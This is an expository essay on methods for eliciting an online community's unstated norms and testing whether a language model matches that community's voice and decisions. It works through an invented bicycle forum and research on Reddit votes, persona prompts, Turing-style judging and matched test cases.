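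Pooling the two kinds of question would hide all of this. If one question in a hundred involves a crash, the pooled rating for a curt reply is 0.99 × 2.2 − 0.01 × 1.4, or about 2.16, close to the 2.2 for ordinary questions. Rare exceptions barely change an average curve for the same reason that they barely change a model's average loss.

The curves also don't show whether the regulars want a gentler tone after a crash or want somebody to ask about injuries, even curtly ("You hurt? Hit your head?"). Telling these apart requires a curt reply that asks about injuries.

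### Computing the curve from comments

Few groups will rate replies for a researcher, so Park, Li and colleagues (2024) used votes to estimate such curves in *ValueScope*. They studied 13 Reddit communities on six dimensions: politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and verbosity.

Plotting real votes against, say, sarcasm doesn't work well. Nearly everything on r/shittyaskscience, a parody of a science forum, is sarcastic, so there is little to compare it with. A sarcastic comment may also get votes because it is funny or early. ValueScope gets around this by comparing each comment with altered versions of itself:

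1. A language model rewrites a real comment at five levels of one dimension, for example from very casual to very formal, and tries to keep the content the same.
2. A classifier places the original and each rewrite on the scale for that dimension. It learned the scale from pairs of comments that GPT-4 had compared.
3. Another model, trained on the forum's actual votes, predicts the net votes that each version would get under the same post at the same time.
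4. The researchers compare the change in predicted votes with the change on the scale, and average over many comments.

In their illustration, rewriting "ty!" as "thank you" raises the formality score from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted votes from 2 to 5. They treat the three extra predicted votes as the benefit of the 0.2 increase in formality.

The results mostly fit what the communities' rules suggest. On r/askscience, serious and supportive comments got the most approval. In the politics forums, members liked formal and neutral comments about equally, but their approval dropped steeply as comments became casual.

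The curves are still uncertain because they rest on predicted votes for rewritten comments, and both the predictions and the rewrites are imperfect. Given two real comments, the vote model correctly picked the one with more votes 73.9% of the time. Annotators familiar with the topics judged about 71% of the rewrites suitable to post, compared with 91% of the originals. The method could help find prohibitions by producing a kind of comment that nobody in the forum ever writes, but the vote model has never seen members react to such a comment and has to extrapolate. The six dimensions also cover only manner, so a researcher who wanted to find the fork prohibition this way would first have to think of a dimension such as how definite a verdict the reply gives from a photograph.

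### Votes go to people who sound sure

Votes are biased by how a post is written, which matters a good deal for the invented forum. Goyal and colleagues analysed 11 million posts from 100 Reddit communities. They compared highly upvoted posts with less successful ones from the same community and day, and adjusted for the author's earlier record. Hedged language lowered a post's odds of a high score, while each standard deviation of extra readability raised them by about 40%. These estimates are causal only if no unmeasured factor affects both the writing and the votes, which the researchers acknowledge they can't test.

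Moderators sometimes lean the same way. Chandrasekharan and colleagues list excessive hedging among the things that moderators remove in one large cluster of forums.

Voters favor a confident answer like "Clearcoat, ride it" over a hedge like "Can't call that from a photo", and they don't see the fork snap later. A researcher who inferred the forum's norms from votes could therefore conclude that the forum approves of what the fork prohibition forbids, and a developer who trained a model on those votes would pass the mistake on. Goyal and colleagues treat votes as a sign of approval, not a guarantee of accuracy or quality.

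Comparing votes on comments within one thread helps a little, because it removes differences in how many people saw the thread. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search feature, measures approval this way. But a confident wrong answer can still get more votes than a careful one in the same thread. Votes are probably decent evidence of how members like things said, but for norms about what a reply may safely claim, it is better to ask people who know the reasons for those norms.

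### Members' own accounts

Asking members directly what their unstated norms are rarely reveals much. In *Research Borderlands*, Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025) found a better way to ask about the writing norms of academic fields. They began by surveying 78 interdisciplinary researchers. Of these, 66 had rewritten a paper for a different field, and they nearly always changed the introduction.

The team then interviewed ten of them, mostly senior, for an hour each. Beforehand, each interviewee chose two or more versions of the introduction to one of their own papers, written for different fields. In the interview, they went through the differences on screen and explained why they had made each change. This probably works because the paper is the same, so many of the changes reflect what the interviewee thought the new readers would expect. It also gives people specific changes to explain,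 which may remind them of reasons they would never have volunteered.

Nine of the ten interviewees talked about reframing, which means presenting a different part of the work as the main contribution. Seven mentioned length, five mentioned the weight some fields give to numbers, and four mentioned adjusting jargon. One had upset reviewers by using the word "minorities" and felt that the wrong word marks the writer as an outsider. A researcher could hardly have learned this from votes or removals.

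These numbers count the interviewees who brought up each topic, not those who agreed about it. An interviewee who didn't bring up formality may well have had a view about it. Of the three who did, two meant the quality of the prose and the third meant stating ideas mathematically. When citing, some interviewees felt obliged to show that they had read a field's classics, while another cited whatever suited the project.

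Experts can be wrong about their own groups too. One interviewee said of these norms that "because they're not stated, you can only speculate based on observation." Bhatt and colleagues therefore turned some of the reported norms into measurements and applied them to papers from 11 communities. The measurements showed differences between fields, including some that the interviewees had described.

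On the invented forum, the best person to ask might be a mechanic who also serves customers in a shop. He could answer the same ten questions twice, once as he would at the counter and once as he would on the forum. He should then explain each difference and what stayed the same. If he refuses in both places to approve a fork from a photograph, that norm probably comes from the trade rather than the forum, but a model answering on the forum still has to follow it.

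### Deliberate breaches

Another way to find out what people take for granted is to violate it and watch how they react. In the 1960s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked his students to spend between fifteen minutes and an hour at home behaving as if they were lodgers, which meant being polite and formal with their parents. Many families were bewildered or angry and asked whether the student was ill or had quarrelled with someone. Families have no rule against good manners, but the students' politeness broke an unstated norm, much as the politeness of the help-desk reply would on the bicycle forum.

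Garfinkel also had students haggle over goods with fixed prices. Many dreaded it, but some found that they could get a discount. People may believe something is prohibited only because nobody tests it, and a researcher who relied on their reluctance alone would record a norm that the shops barely enforced.

Deliberately breaching a norm in a live community is hard to justify. Garfinkel's families hadn't agreed to take part, though they at least got an explanation afterwards. To breach the fork prohibition on a real forum, a researcher would have to tell a stranger to ride on a cracked fork. Even a harmless breach takes up volunteers' time and can change the norm under study. Goyal and colleagues decided against randomised experiments partly because manipulating users' posts would be unethical or unrealistic.

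Researchers have two reasonable substitutes. They can look for accidental breaches, most of which will come from newcomers, and read how regulars responded. They can also show invented breaches to members who have agreed to take part. Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, recommend vignettes, or short descriptions of cases, where real experiments aren't feasible. People may well judge a breach more harshly in a vignette than they would in a thread, so their answers are better evidence of which acts they consider wrong than of how harshly anyone would punish them.

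### Telling a norm from a habit

Even a complete record of what members do wouldn't show which of their practices are norms. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) makes this point with simulated groups of language model agents. In each of 20 rounds, twelve agents in groups of four received 10 tokens each and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by a factor of 1.6 and the group split it equally, so an agent got back only 0.4 of a token for each token it put in.

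An agent in this game might contribute a lot because it believes the group expects it to, because generous agents get better partners later, or because it is copying the others. The contributions would look the same in each case, so after each round the researchers privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. Agents could decline to answer the second question if the group's expectations weren't clear.

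By the last rounds, agents who could discuss their choices but didn't choose their partners nearly agreed about what contribution was typical (a spread of about 0.1 tokens), but agreed less about what was acceptable (about 0.3 tokens). Both answers also helped predict behavior, since an agent who contributed less than either figure tended to contribute more in the next round.

Asking the questions also raised contributions by between 0.58 and 1.39 tokens, depending on the model, because the agents saw their earlier answers when they next decided. The experiment used small models in a very simple game, and Muralidharan and colleagues warn against reading the answers as direct evidence of what the models represent internally. Even so, researchers studying people should also collect a group's ordinary behaviour before asking about expectations.

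For human groups, Bicchieri and colleagues distinguish several kinds of shared practice by what sustains them. Short replies on the invented forum could be any of these:

| Why a regular keeps his replies short | Kind of practice | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| He types on a phone with greasy hands | Rational response | A keyboard |
| He learned to write that way and never thought about it | Custom | A good reason to write more |
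| Everyone else does, so readers skim anything longer | Descriptive norm | Other people writing at length |
| He thinks it is wrong to waste people's time | Moral rule | A change in his own view |
| Others do it, and they think he should too | Social norm | Learning that they had stopped, or no longer minded |

Asking group members a few questions can separate these explanations. Out of ten regulars, how many keep their replies short? How many think that people should? Do you think so yourself? What would you do if most of them stopped, or stopped minding? What happens to someone who writes three paragraphs? The fourth question matters most, because a social norm depends on what other people do and think.

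Researchers need to ask separately how far people approve of a behaviour and how common they think it is. In *Extending the return potential model with a descriptive normative belief measures*, Wallen asked boaters about steps to stop the spread of invasive species, and found that their answers to the two questions differed significantly.

Moral rules complicate this a little. A regular might refuse to approve a cracked fork even if everybody else did. For judging a model, that refusal still counts as one of the group's norms as long as members expect it of one another and object to breaches. If members write short replies only because they have greasy hands or are typing on a phone, brevity isn't a norm, and a model that writes slightly longer replies hasn't broken one.

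### Writing the list

A list of testable norms should let two people who have never met apply it to a new reply and mostly agree. One way to get there is as follows:

1. Collect candidates from removals, approval, interviews and accidental breaches, and note where each one came from. Include acts that never occur, since the other sources will miss them.
2. Write each candidate as a situation and an act, so that a particular reply can clearly break it. "Regulars care about safety" won't do. "Don't call a cracked fork safe from a photograph" will.
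3. Find the scope by changing the case until members change their minds. They might say the same about a cracked handlebar but not about a scratched frame.
4. Ask when breaking the norm would be the right thing to do, and record the exceptions.
5. Have members who didn't propose the candidates judge concrete cases privately, before any discussion, and let them say that they have no view. Ask them the expectation questions as well.
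6. Decide in advance how much agreement is enough, then date the list and close it before anyone sees the model's answers.

For the invented forum, with 20 members judging, part of the list might look like this:

| Norm | Scope | Exceptions | Members who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't call a cracked part safe from a photograph | Forks, stems and handlebars | None that anyone could think of | 20 of 20 |
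| Ask about injuries before discussing the bike | Recent crashes | The poster has already said he is fine | 18 of 20 |
| Keep advice short and blunt | Mechanical questions | The poster reports a crash | 17 of 20 |
| Don't recommend a brand | Questions about parts | The poster asks for one | 11 of 20 |

The shares are imprecise. If the 20 are a random sample of members and 17 of them agree, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. The forum does not have a norm about brands in any useful sense, so it would be unfair to mark a model wrong for recommending a brand. The row is still worth keeping, so that nobody later infers such a norm from a few angry comments and adds it to the test.

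### Who speaks for the group

The figure of 17 out of 20 depends on which 20 people the researcher asked. Moderators are easy to find and know the rules, but their interests differ from other members' interests. One of the eight norms that Chandrasekharan and colleagues found almost everywhere was against abusing or criticising moderators. They note that most who broke it were members unhappy with something the moderators had done. Moderators enforce this norm, but members might not vote for it. Park, Li and colleagues have the opposite limitation, because they infer norms from members' votes and leave the moderators out.

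Bicchieri's work suggests asking members which people's opinions matter to them when they decide what to do. Bicchieri and colleagues call these people a member's reference network and stress that identifying them takes evidence. On the invented forum, the network might be a dozen long-time members, even though thousands of people have accounts.

Silent members are a problem for every method here. People who read without posting never have a comment removed, and they seldom give interviews. Some may have left after being scolded, which makes the remaining members look more united than the group once was. A researcher can invite a random sample of account holders as well as the regulars, and report the two separately. If regulars enjoy a group's bluntness but most readers only tolerate it, a developer should know that before building a bot to reproduce it. Readers may also not know the norms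 well, so their answers shouldn't automatically cancel out those of the people who uphold them.

An average rating can hide a split among members. In the invented ratings above, a plain reply to a crashed rider averaged +1.2, which could mean that regulars mildly approved of it, or that 14 gave it +3 and 6 gave it −3. Where members are split like this, the list should record both positions. A test can then accept either answer, or check whether the model can identify the disagreement.

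### Norms that change

Park, Li and colleagues tracked norms from 2019 to 2023 and found that some changed quickly. Around the 2020 presidential election, approval of humour and supportiveness rose steeply in both the Republican and Democratic forums, then declined. When some members of r/wallstreetbets, a forum for risky share trading, left to start a less toxic one, the new forum became more supportive and less humorous, while r/wallstreetbets became less supportive and more humorous.

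Jackson's measures predict such changes, though fairly weakly. Norms that members felt strongly about (high intensity) but disagreed on (low crystallization) tended to shift more in later years. Together, intensity and crystallization explained 9% to 28% of the variation in later change, depending on the dimension, which is enough to decide which entries on a list to recheck first.

Old evidence can also obscure a current norm. Fifteen years ago, regulars of the invented forum may have judged steel forks from photographs. If a researcher counts those posts together with recent ones, a prohibition that every regular now follows will look like a tendency, and a model that breaks it one time in ten will seem to fit in.

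## Comparing the model with the group on real cases

Once the list of norms is final, an evaluator can give the model the same posts that members answered. For the invented bicycle forum, she might take 200 recent threads that the model can't have seen in training, hide the replies, and have the model answer each opening post. She should also set aside one regular's reply from each thread and score it the same way as the model's. Regulars don't always sound alike or agree, so a model that scores 80% where they score 82% is doing well.

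Each reply gets a voice score for how much it sounds like the group and a norm score for whether its decision follows the group's norms. If possible, different people should give the two scores, because a grader who enjoys a curt, knowing reply may judge its advice too leniently. It also helps to have someone summarize what each reply does in a plain note, such as "tells the rider to keep using the fork", and to grade norms from the notes alone.

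### Measuring voice with classifiers

A classifier trained on several forums, like Tran and Ostendorf's, can estimate how strongly a reply resembles this forum's posts rather than another's. But a reply stuffed with jargon could score higher than most real posts. A harder test is to train a classifier to tell the model's replies from members' replies. If its accuracy on new replies is near 50%, it is doing no better than guessing.

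*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) applied this harder test to nine open-weight models, most of them small. The models wrote replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum. When the prompt described the user the model was imitating, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. Adding ten of the user's own replies lowered its accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. The description itself barely lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it.

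The settings that best fooled the classifier also produced replies further in meaning from what the real users had written. On Reddit, the median similarity score fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Pagan and colleagues then had each model write 20 candidate replies, and picked out the one most likely to pass as human and the one closest in meaning to the real reply. These were the same candidate only 5% to 10% of the time, and chance would give 5%. So a developer who posts the draft that sounds most like a regular is probably not also selecting for what a regular would have said. But the real reply is only one user's answer, and some of the other drafts may have been just as acceptable to the group.

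With a classifier, breaking a norm can also lower the model's voice score. If the model often declares forks safe and the regulars never do, the classifier will use the words "ride it" to tell them apart. Replacing most content words with their parts of speech, as Tran and Ostendorf did, reduces this problem.

### Counting linguistic features

An evaluator can't tell from a classifier's accuracy what is wrong with a model's voice. To find out, she can count particular features in the model's replies and in members' replies, then divide the model's rate by the members' rate. The absolute value of the ratio's natural logarithm treats overuse and underuse alike. If members hedge 4 times per 1,000 words, a model that hedges 8 times has a ratio of 2 and one that hedges 2 times has a ratio of ½, and both score 0.69.

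In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 94 such features, including pronouns, word length, sentence structure and how concrete the vocabulary is. They collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from communities of lower and higher socioeconomic status. They gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of each text to complete, then compared each completion with the original continuation.

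Asking the models to keep the same style, tone and diction made little difference. Stating the writer's social class did change the output, but often too much or in the wrong direction. Bassignana and colleagues describe the typical result as "approximation or caricature". On Reddit, higher-status writers used slightly longer words than lower-status ones, and all four models exaggerated the gap. The higher-status writers also wrote shorter posts, but two of the models wrote longer posts for them.

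A model can overuse a group's features and produce a caricature, so a higher count of those features should not be treated as a better voice. If regulars of the invented forum give a torque setting in one reply out of five, a model that gives one every time has missed the voice, even if each reply looks authentic. Bassignana and colleagues call their features surface metrics, and they inferred social class from proxies such as subreddits about frugality and hobbies such as sailing. Counting surface features would not show whether the advice was any good.

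### Blind judgement by members

Members can also judge the voice without knowing who wrote what. The usual format comes from Alan Turing's imitation game. *Who are you?* (2026) describes the original, in which an interrogator exchanged messages with a woman and with a man impersonating her, and had to decide which was the woman. Harry Collins and Robert Evans turned the game into a method for studying groups. Their paper *Quantifying the Tacit* describes trials with colour-blind people, blind people and people with perfect pitch, as well as games about more familiar social groups.

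Collins and Evans (2015) set out the theory behind it in *Expertise Revisited I*. They argue that a person can come to understand a group's way of life through immersion in its talk, without joining in the activity, and they call this interactional expertise. Collins, who wasn't a physicist, acquired it among gravitational-wave physicists and could argue with them about their detectors. Their bold conjecture is that someone with enough of this expertise would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They expected games with blind participants to show where the conjecture failed, and were surprised to find no limit.

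Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, played the game in Finnish with a language model as the impostor. Each of 36 judges typed questions and saw two answers, one from another participant and one from ChatGPT 5.2. After each pair of answers, the judge chose the human, rated their confidence and wrote down a reason. The main measure was the identification ratio:

IR = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

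The ratio runs from −1 to 1, and guessing gives about 0. In the final judgements, 17 judges were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided, so the ratio was (17 − 16)/36, or about 0.03. The researchers had predicted that the judges would beat chance, and counted this result as a pass for the model.

The result is uncertain because there were only 36 judges. The spread of the scores implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges who never abstained would be right 68% of the time. Prompts matter too. According to *Who are you?*, judges in another study took GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt for human in 73% of games, while the best prompt for GPT-4 achieved 49.7%. Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own role prompt so that their skill at prompting wouldn't affect the result.

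For the invented forum, regulars would serve as both the judges and the human respondents, and each judge would try to pick out the other regular. The evaluator could instead show the judges whole threads, as in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), where participants saw a real Reddit conversation beside a generated one. She would still want a classifier, because *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) reports that generated posts can look plausible one at a time but differ consistently from human posts when a researcher analyses many together.

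### Why passing as a member is weak evidence about norms

Judges in these games seem to rely heavily on voice. In 23 rounds of the Finnish study, judges explained their choice by citing colloquial language, which they always took as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times, because the colloquial answer usually came from the model. In earlier games with human impostors, language had been the most reliable clue. Language models often avoid the slight mistakes in a group's speech that outsiders who haven't lived among the group tend to make.

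A judge may also never ask about a situation in which a norm applies. The Finnish judges each asked about five questions. If one thread in a hundred on the invented forum reports a crash, about 95% of judges who see five threads would see no crash report, so they couldn't notice that the model hadn't learned to ask about injuries.

Another problem is that the judge is trying to pick out the real member, not deciding whether either answer is acceptable. Real members sometimes break norms, so a regular might think "Clearcoat, ride it" is a stupid thing to write and still conclude that a regular wrote it.

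Segersven and Henttonen would not treat a pass as mere mimicry, because talking fluently with insiders takes considerable competence. That seems right, and a long game with demanding judges would be better evidence than a short one. The evaluator can probably learn more about norms from failures than from passes, if judges give their reasons. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier game among rock climbers in which the model handled slang and facts well but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. If regulars of the bicycle forum wrote "nobody here would call that from a photo", the evaluator would learn about one of the forum's norms as well as its voice.

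### Scoring decisions: relationship advice on Reddit

The norm score is the share of cases in which the group's norms allow the model's decision. It should cover only cases where a norm on the list applies. Few studies of real communities have such a list, so researchers usually compare the model with what members wrote.

Van Nuenen (2026) makes the most detailed comparison of this kind in *Recognition Without Authorization*. He collected posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers for advice about trouble with a partner. He kept the 11,565 posts that had at least one substantial, upvoted comment, and used the highest-voted one as the group's answer. Four inexpensive models then answered the same posts: Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek v3.2 and Ministral 8B. They received only the text of each post, with no instructions, so their replies show their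 default behavior.

Van Nuenen measured the replies by counting words and phrases from fixed lists:

| Measure | What it compares | Top comments | The four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave ratio | "Leave", "divorce", "dump" and similar, as a share of these plus "stay", "communicate", "forgive" and similar | 0.58 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Certainty ratio | "Definitely", "never" and similar, as a share of these plus hedges such as "maybe" | 0.42 | 0.15 to 0.28 |
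| Deontic modal ratio | "Should", "must" and similar, as a share of these plus "might", "could" and similar | 0.40 | 0.09 to 0.20 |
| Therapy density | "Boundaries", "healing" and similar, per 1,000 tokens | 2.4 | 4.7 to 11.0 |
| Action-to-validation ratio | Phrases that permit an action, for each phrase that affirms or sympathises | 5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The models used words such as "toxic" and "gaslighting" about as often as the commenters did. Their replies seemed to identify a problem but were much less likely to tell the poster to act on it, which van Nuenen calls "recognition without authorization". One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling, told her she didn't need his permission to live her life, and advised her to start planning her exit. GPT-4.1-nano's reply called her frustration understandable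 and suggested an open conversation about boundaries, and perhaps couples counselling.

Failing to see the harm doesn't explain all of this. Van Nuenen also had the four models classify each post by topic, and on 891 posts all four chose a category that involved harm. The leave ratio on those posts was 0.64 for the top comments and 0.39 for the models' replies. The models' ratio was 0.28 on posts where none of them saw harm, so recognising harm did move their advice towards leaving, but not nearly as far as the commenters' advice.

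The commenters also varied their use of therapeutic language more from topic to topic, with a standard deviation of 0.99 times the mean, compared with 0.39 for the models. When someone asked how to split the rent with a partner who earned more, the commenter proposed a 60/40 split, while the model wrote about honouring boundaries around financial security. An assistant's default manner therefore brings its own norms, including a preference for talking things through, and a model may apply them where the group's norms differ.

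### What the word lists miss

Word lists are quick to run and easy to inspect, and they don't depend on another language model's judgement. However, they can badly misclassify individual replies. "Don't leave him" contains a leave word, and "you can't communicate with this man" contains a stay word. Length also affects the score. A comment containing only the word "Leave" gets a leave ratio of 1, while a longer reply that ends with advice to leave may score below 0.5 because it first explains what it would take to stay and work on the marriage.

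Van Nuenen had two people compare 50 pairs of human and model replies. In all 20 cases where both saw a clear difference in how strongly the replies favoured leaving, they agreed on which reply favoured it more. They judged the human reply more leave-oriented in 76% of comparisons. This supports the overall contrast, which is all van Nuenen claims, but not the score of any particular reply.

The choice of models also limits the study. Van Nuenen selected them partly for cost, and he acknowledges that none was a frontier system and that limited capacity may explain some of the pattern. The study can't show whether stronger models would give more direct advice or hedge just as much.

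The comparison group is also unusual. Votes tend to favour confident answers, and commenters hear one side of a story and seldom learn how it ended. Van Nuenen therefore treats the forum as a baseline for measuring difference, not a standard of good advice. A low leave ratio shows that a model's advice differs from what this forum endorses, and that difference may sometimes be justified.

### Where the commenters agreed most

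Van Nuenen's strongest claim concerns 153 posts on which at least 70% of the qualifying comments used leave-oriented language. If the models were cautious because the cases were unclear, he reasons, they should have come closer to the commenters here. The gap got wider instead:

| Source of the reply | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 posts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top comments | 0.58 | 0.87 | × 1.50 |
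| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 | × 1.54 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | × 1.40 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 | × 1.68 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 | × 1.70 |

Van Nuenen concludes that the models have a ceiling on how directive they will be, regardless of how clear the situation is. But the last column of the table, which isn't in his paper, shows that the models' ratios rose by about the same factor as the commenters'. When two unequal numbers grow by the same factor, the difference between them grows too. The models evidently did respond to whatever made these posts different. However, the commenters' odds of using a leave word over a stay word rose nearly fivefold and the models' only about twofold, so the models' response looks weaker by that measure.

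The way van Nuenen chose the 153 posts also raises the human figure. He selected threads because their comments contained leave words, then measured leave words in the top comment, which is one of those comments. Even if all threads were alike and comments differed only by chance, picking the threads with the most leave comments would raise the human ratio and leave the models' ratio unchanged. Some of the extra gap on these posts is therefore probably an artefact, though the study gives no way to tell how much. The gap across all 11,565 posts doesn't have this problem.

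Agreement among commenters isn't quite the same as clarity either. Controlling behaviour was the subject of 28% of the 153 posts but only 8% of the whole collection. Van Nuenen suggests that the forum is most certain when a post fits a familiar story, which may not be when the danger is greatest.

An evaluator can avoid the circularity by asking members to read only the opening posts and say privately what the poster should do. She can then use their answers to choose the clear cases, and compare the model with comments that weren't used to choose them.

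### What a persona prompt changed

In a further test on 500 posts, van Nuenen told the models to respond as a commenter on r/relationship_advice would. The gap between models and commenters shrank by 48% for hedging and by 38% for recommending exit. If these posts started with the same average exit gap as the full set, about 0.28, it would have fallen to about 0.18. The permission gap, which compares phrases that authorise action with phrases that validate feelings, grew by 77%.

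Van Nuenen reads this as a model picking up the forum's register without the part that makes it useful to the poster. The models differed considerably. DeepSeek told one poster "DUMP HER", while GPT-4.1-nano mostly became chattier and wrote "I totally get where you're coming from". DeepSeek could evidently give the forum's kind of advice when asked, so inability doesn't explain its milder default. Van Nuenen thinks safety training plausibly explains it, but his design can't separate the effects of safety training from those of training data or other post-training.

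The 77% figure needs more caution than the other two. The action phrases in the published list are permissions such as "you can leave", "you're allowed to" and "you don't owe". "DUMP HER", one of the bluntest instructions in the study, matches none of them, so it wouldn't count as an authorising phrase. A model that switched from permissions to commands could therefore appear to authorise less while telling people more plainly what to do. The two human coders checked certainty, leave-orientation and therapeutic framing, but not permission. The persona prompt clearly moved the models towards the forum in tone and partly in advice, but it is uncertain whether the prompt made them worse at giving permission.

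### When averages agree and decisions don't

All of van Nuenen's ratios are averages over many replies. Even if a model matched the commenters' 0.58 exactly, it could be telling the wrong people to leave. Six threads from the invented bicycle forum show how:

| Photograph in the post | Regulars | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Crack in a fork | Stop riding | Keep riding |
| Crack in a stem | Stop riding | Stop riding |
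| Crack in a handlebar | Stop riding | Keep riding |
| Scratched paint on a frame | Keep riding | Stop riding |
| Light rust on a chain | Keep riding | Keep riding |
| Torn saddle cover | Keep riding | Stop riding |

The regulars' replies and the model's replies each advise "stop riding" in three of the six threads, so the overall rates are identical. But their advice matches in only two threads, and the model's replies would let two people keep riding on cracked parts.

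Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with Care*, found a less extreme version of this in a benchmark called CARE. CARE contains 9,947 real comments from 207 Reddit communities, reacting to 2,166 news articles about the pandemic in 2020. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each wrote one comment per post under three prompts. The first prompt gave only the headline and the start of the article, and the second added the community's name. The third also included the community's description of itself and told the model to reason step by step before commenting. GPT-5 then labelled the tone of every real and simulated comment with one adjective, and the researchers sorted these adjectives into positive, negative, and neutral or mixed attitudes.

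When the prompt named the community, the models got better at reproducing which communities were more negative on average and which had more varied reactions. They improved little or not at all on single posts. The share of simulated comments whose attitude matched the community's reaction rose from 0.59 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and fell from 0.63 to 0.62 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the clearest example, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned how often to be sarcastic but not when. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic. The model was sarcastic in 37% of its comments when it had no information about the community, and in 22% with the fullest prompt. Yet the share of its comments whose tone matched any of the real reactions to the same post fell from 36% to 31%.

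Wen and colleagues say the gains largely collapse for single events, which may slightly overstate the drop. A randomly chosen tone would match the community's attitude 40% of the time, and even the most upvoted real comment matched it only 68% of the time, so a model that matched it 63% of the time had little room to improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also got better at ranking posts from the most negatively received to the most positively received. Its correlation with the real ranking rose from 0.13 to 0.34, compared with 0.57 for the most upvoted comment.

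The improvement was also uneven across communities. Naming the community brought Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview closer to the real tones in 95 communities and took it further away in 75. A developer who read only the overall score could easily deploy the model in a community where the match got worse.

CARE measures how people react to news, which is closer to voice than to a norm about what to do. Its labels may also favour the models slightly. GPT-5 was given the community's name when it labelled each comment, so the community's reputation may have influenced how it labelled ambiguous comments. Evaluators who use this method should hide the name from the labeller.

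Even case-by-case agreement can mislead when the important cases are rare. If members take some action in a share p of threads, and a model takes it equally often but in random threads, they will agree in p² + (1 − p)² of threads on average, which is 50% for p = 0.5 and 98% for p = 0.01. On the invented forum, a model that asked about injuries in 10 random threads out of 1,000 would match the regulars' overall rate and agree with them in about 98% of threads, but it would usually miss all 10 riders who had crashed.

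The evaluator should therefore score the exceptions separately, but her 200 threads probably won't contain enough of them. She can expect about two crash reports and has a 13% chance of finding none.

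## Testing exceptions and prohibitions with matched cases

An evaluator who wants a hundred crash reports from the invented forum will have to write most of them herself, which lets her write them as matched cases. These are pairs of test cases that differ only in the one fact that should change the decision under a norm. A model that gives the same answer to both has not accounted for that fact, even if it sounds like a regular on the forum.

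### Writing a pair

For the norm about injured riders, the procedure might go like this:

1. Take one norm from the closed list, along with one of its exceptions or limits.
2. Write an ordinary case, such as "Hit a pothole last night. Front wheel's bent and rubs the brake. True it or bin it?"
3. Change only the fact that should alter the decision, so that the post begins "Hit a pothole last night and went over the bars."
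4. Show each version to different members, without mentioning the norm, and ask what a regular should reply. Drop the pair unless they agree on both answers.
5. Give the model each version in a separate conversation, several times.

Neither the members nor the model should see both versions, since the difference would reveal what is being tested. Seeing both can also change the answers. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models judging the writers of equivalent tweets in two dialects showed more bias when they saw the tweets together.

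A third version, in which the poster writes "went over the bars, not a scratch on me", is often worth adding. The regulars can go back to being blunt because he has already said he is fine. A model that softens its reply at any mention of a fall will get this version wrong.

The evaluator should count a pair as passed only if the model gets both versions right. A model that asks every poster about injuries would get all the crash cases right but pass no pairs.

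### Changing the voice and keeping the facts

The reverse control keeps every fact and changes the voice. The pothole post might become "Hi all, first post here! So sorry to bother you, but I hit a pothole last night and my front wheel is bent and rubbing on the brake. Should I get it trued or buy a new one?" Members should confirm that they would decide this case the same way as the curt one. If they would, but the model decides the two cases differently, it is responding to style.

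Suppose the evaluator writes 50 crash cases and 50 matching ordinary cases in each of two voices, and counts how often the model drops its bluntness. These results are invented:

| | Curt poster | Chatty poster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 2 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| Crash reported | 10 of 50 | 25 of 50 |

This model responds more to the poster's tone than to the crash. A chatty tone makes it gentler by 27 points on average (24 without a crash and 30 with one), while a crash makes it gentler by 19 (16 with curt posters and 22 with chatty ones).

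She can also change the voice she asks the model to use. If it tells a poster to stop riding when it answers in plain English but to keep riding when it answers as a forum regular, imitating the forum's voice has probably led it to reproduce some other group's values.

Sociolinguists call the same idea the matched-guise technique. Originally, listeners judged speakers from recordings of the same content in different dialects or languages. Priest (2026) applied the technique to automated decisions about consumer complaints in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*. Two language models rewrote real complaints to a US financial regulator in 36 styles, which varied with the supposed writer's age, education, location and social status. Three systems then decided whether each complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

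On 1,000 complaints held back for the final test, the rates at which groups got money differed by at most 0.5 percentage points. But two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Priest also changed facts while keeping the wording as close as possible, for example by adding a documented bank error, and found that all three systems responded at least 49 times as strongly to facts as to style. This check matters because a system that ignores everything in a complaint would also pass a voice-swap test.

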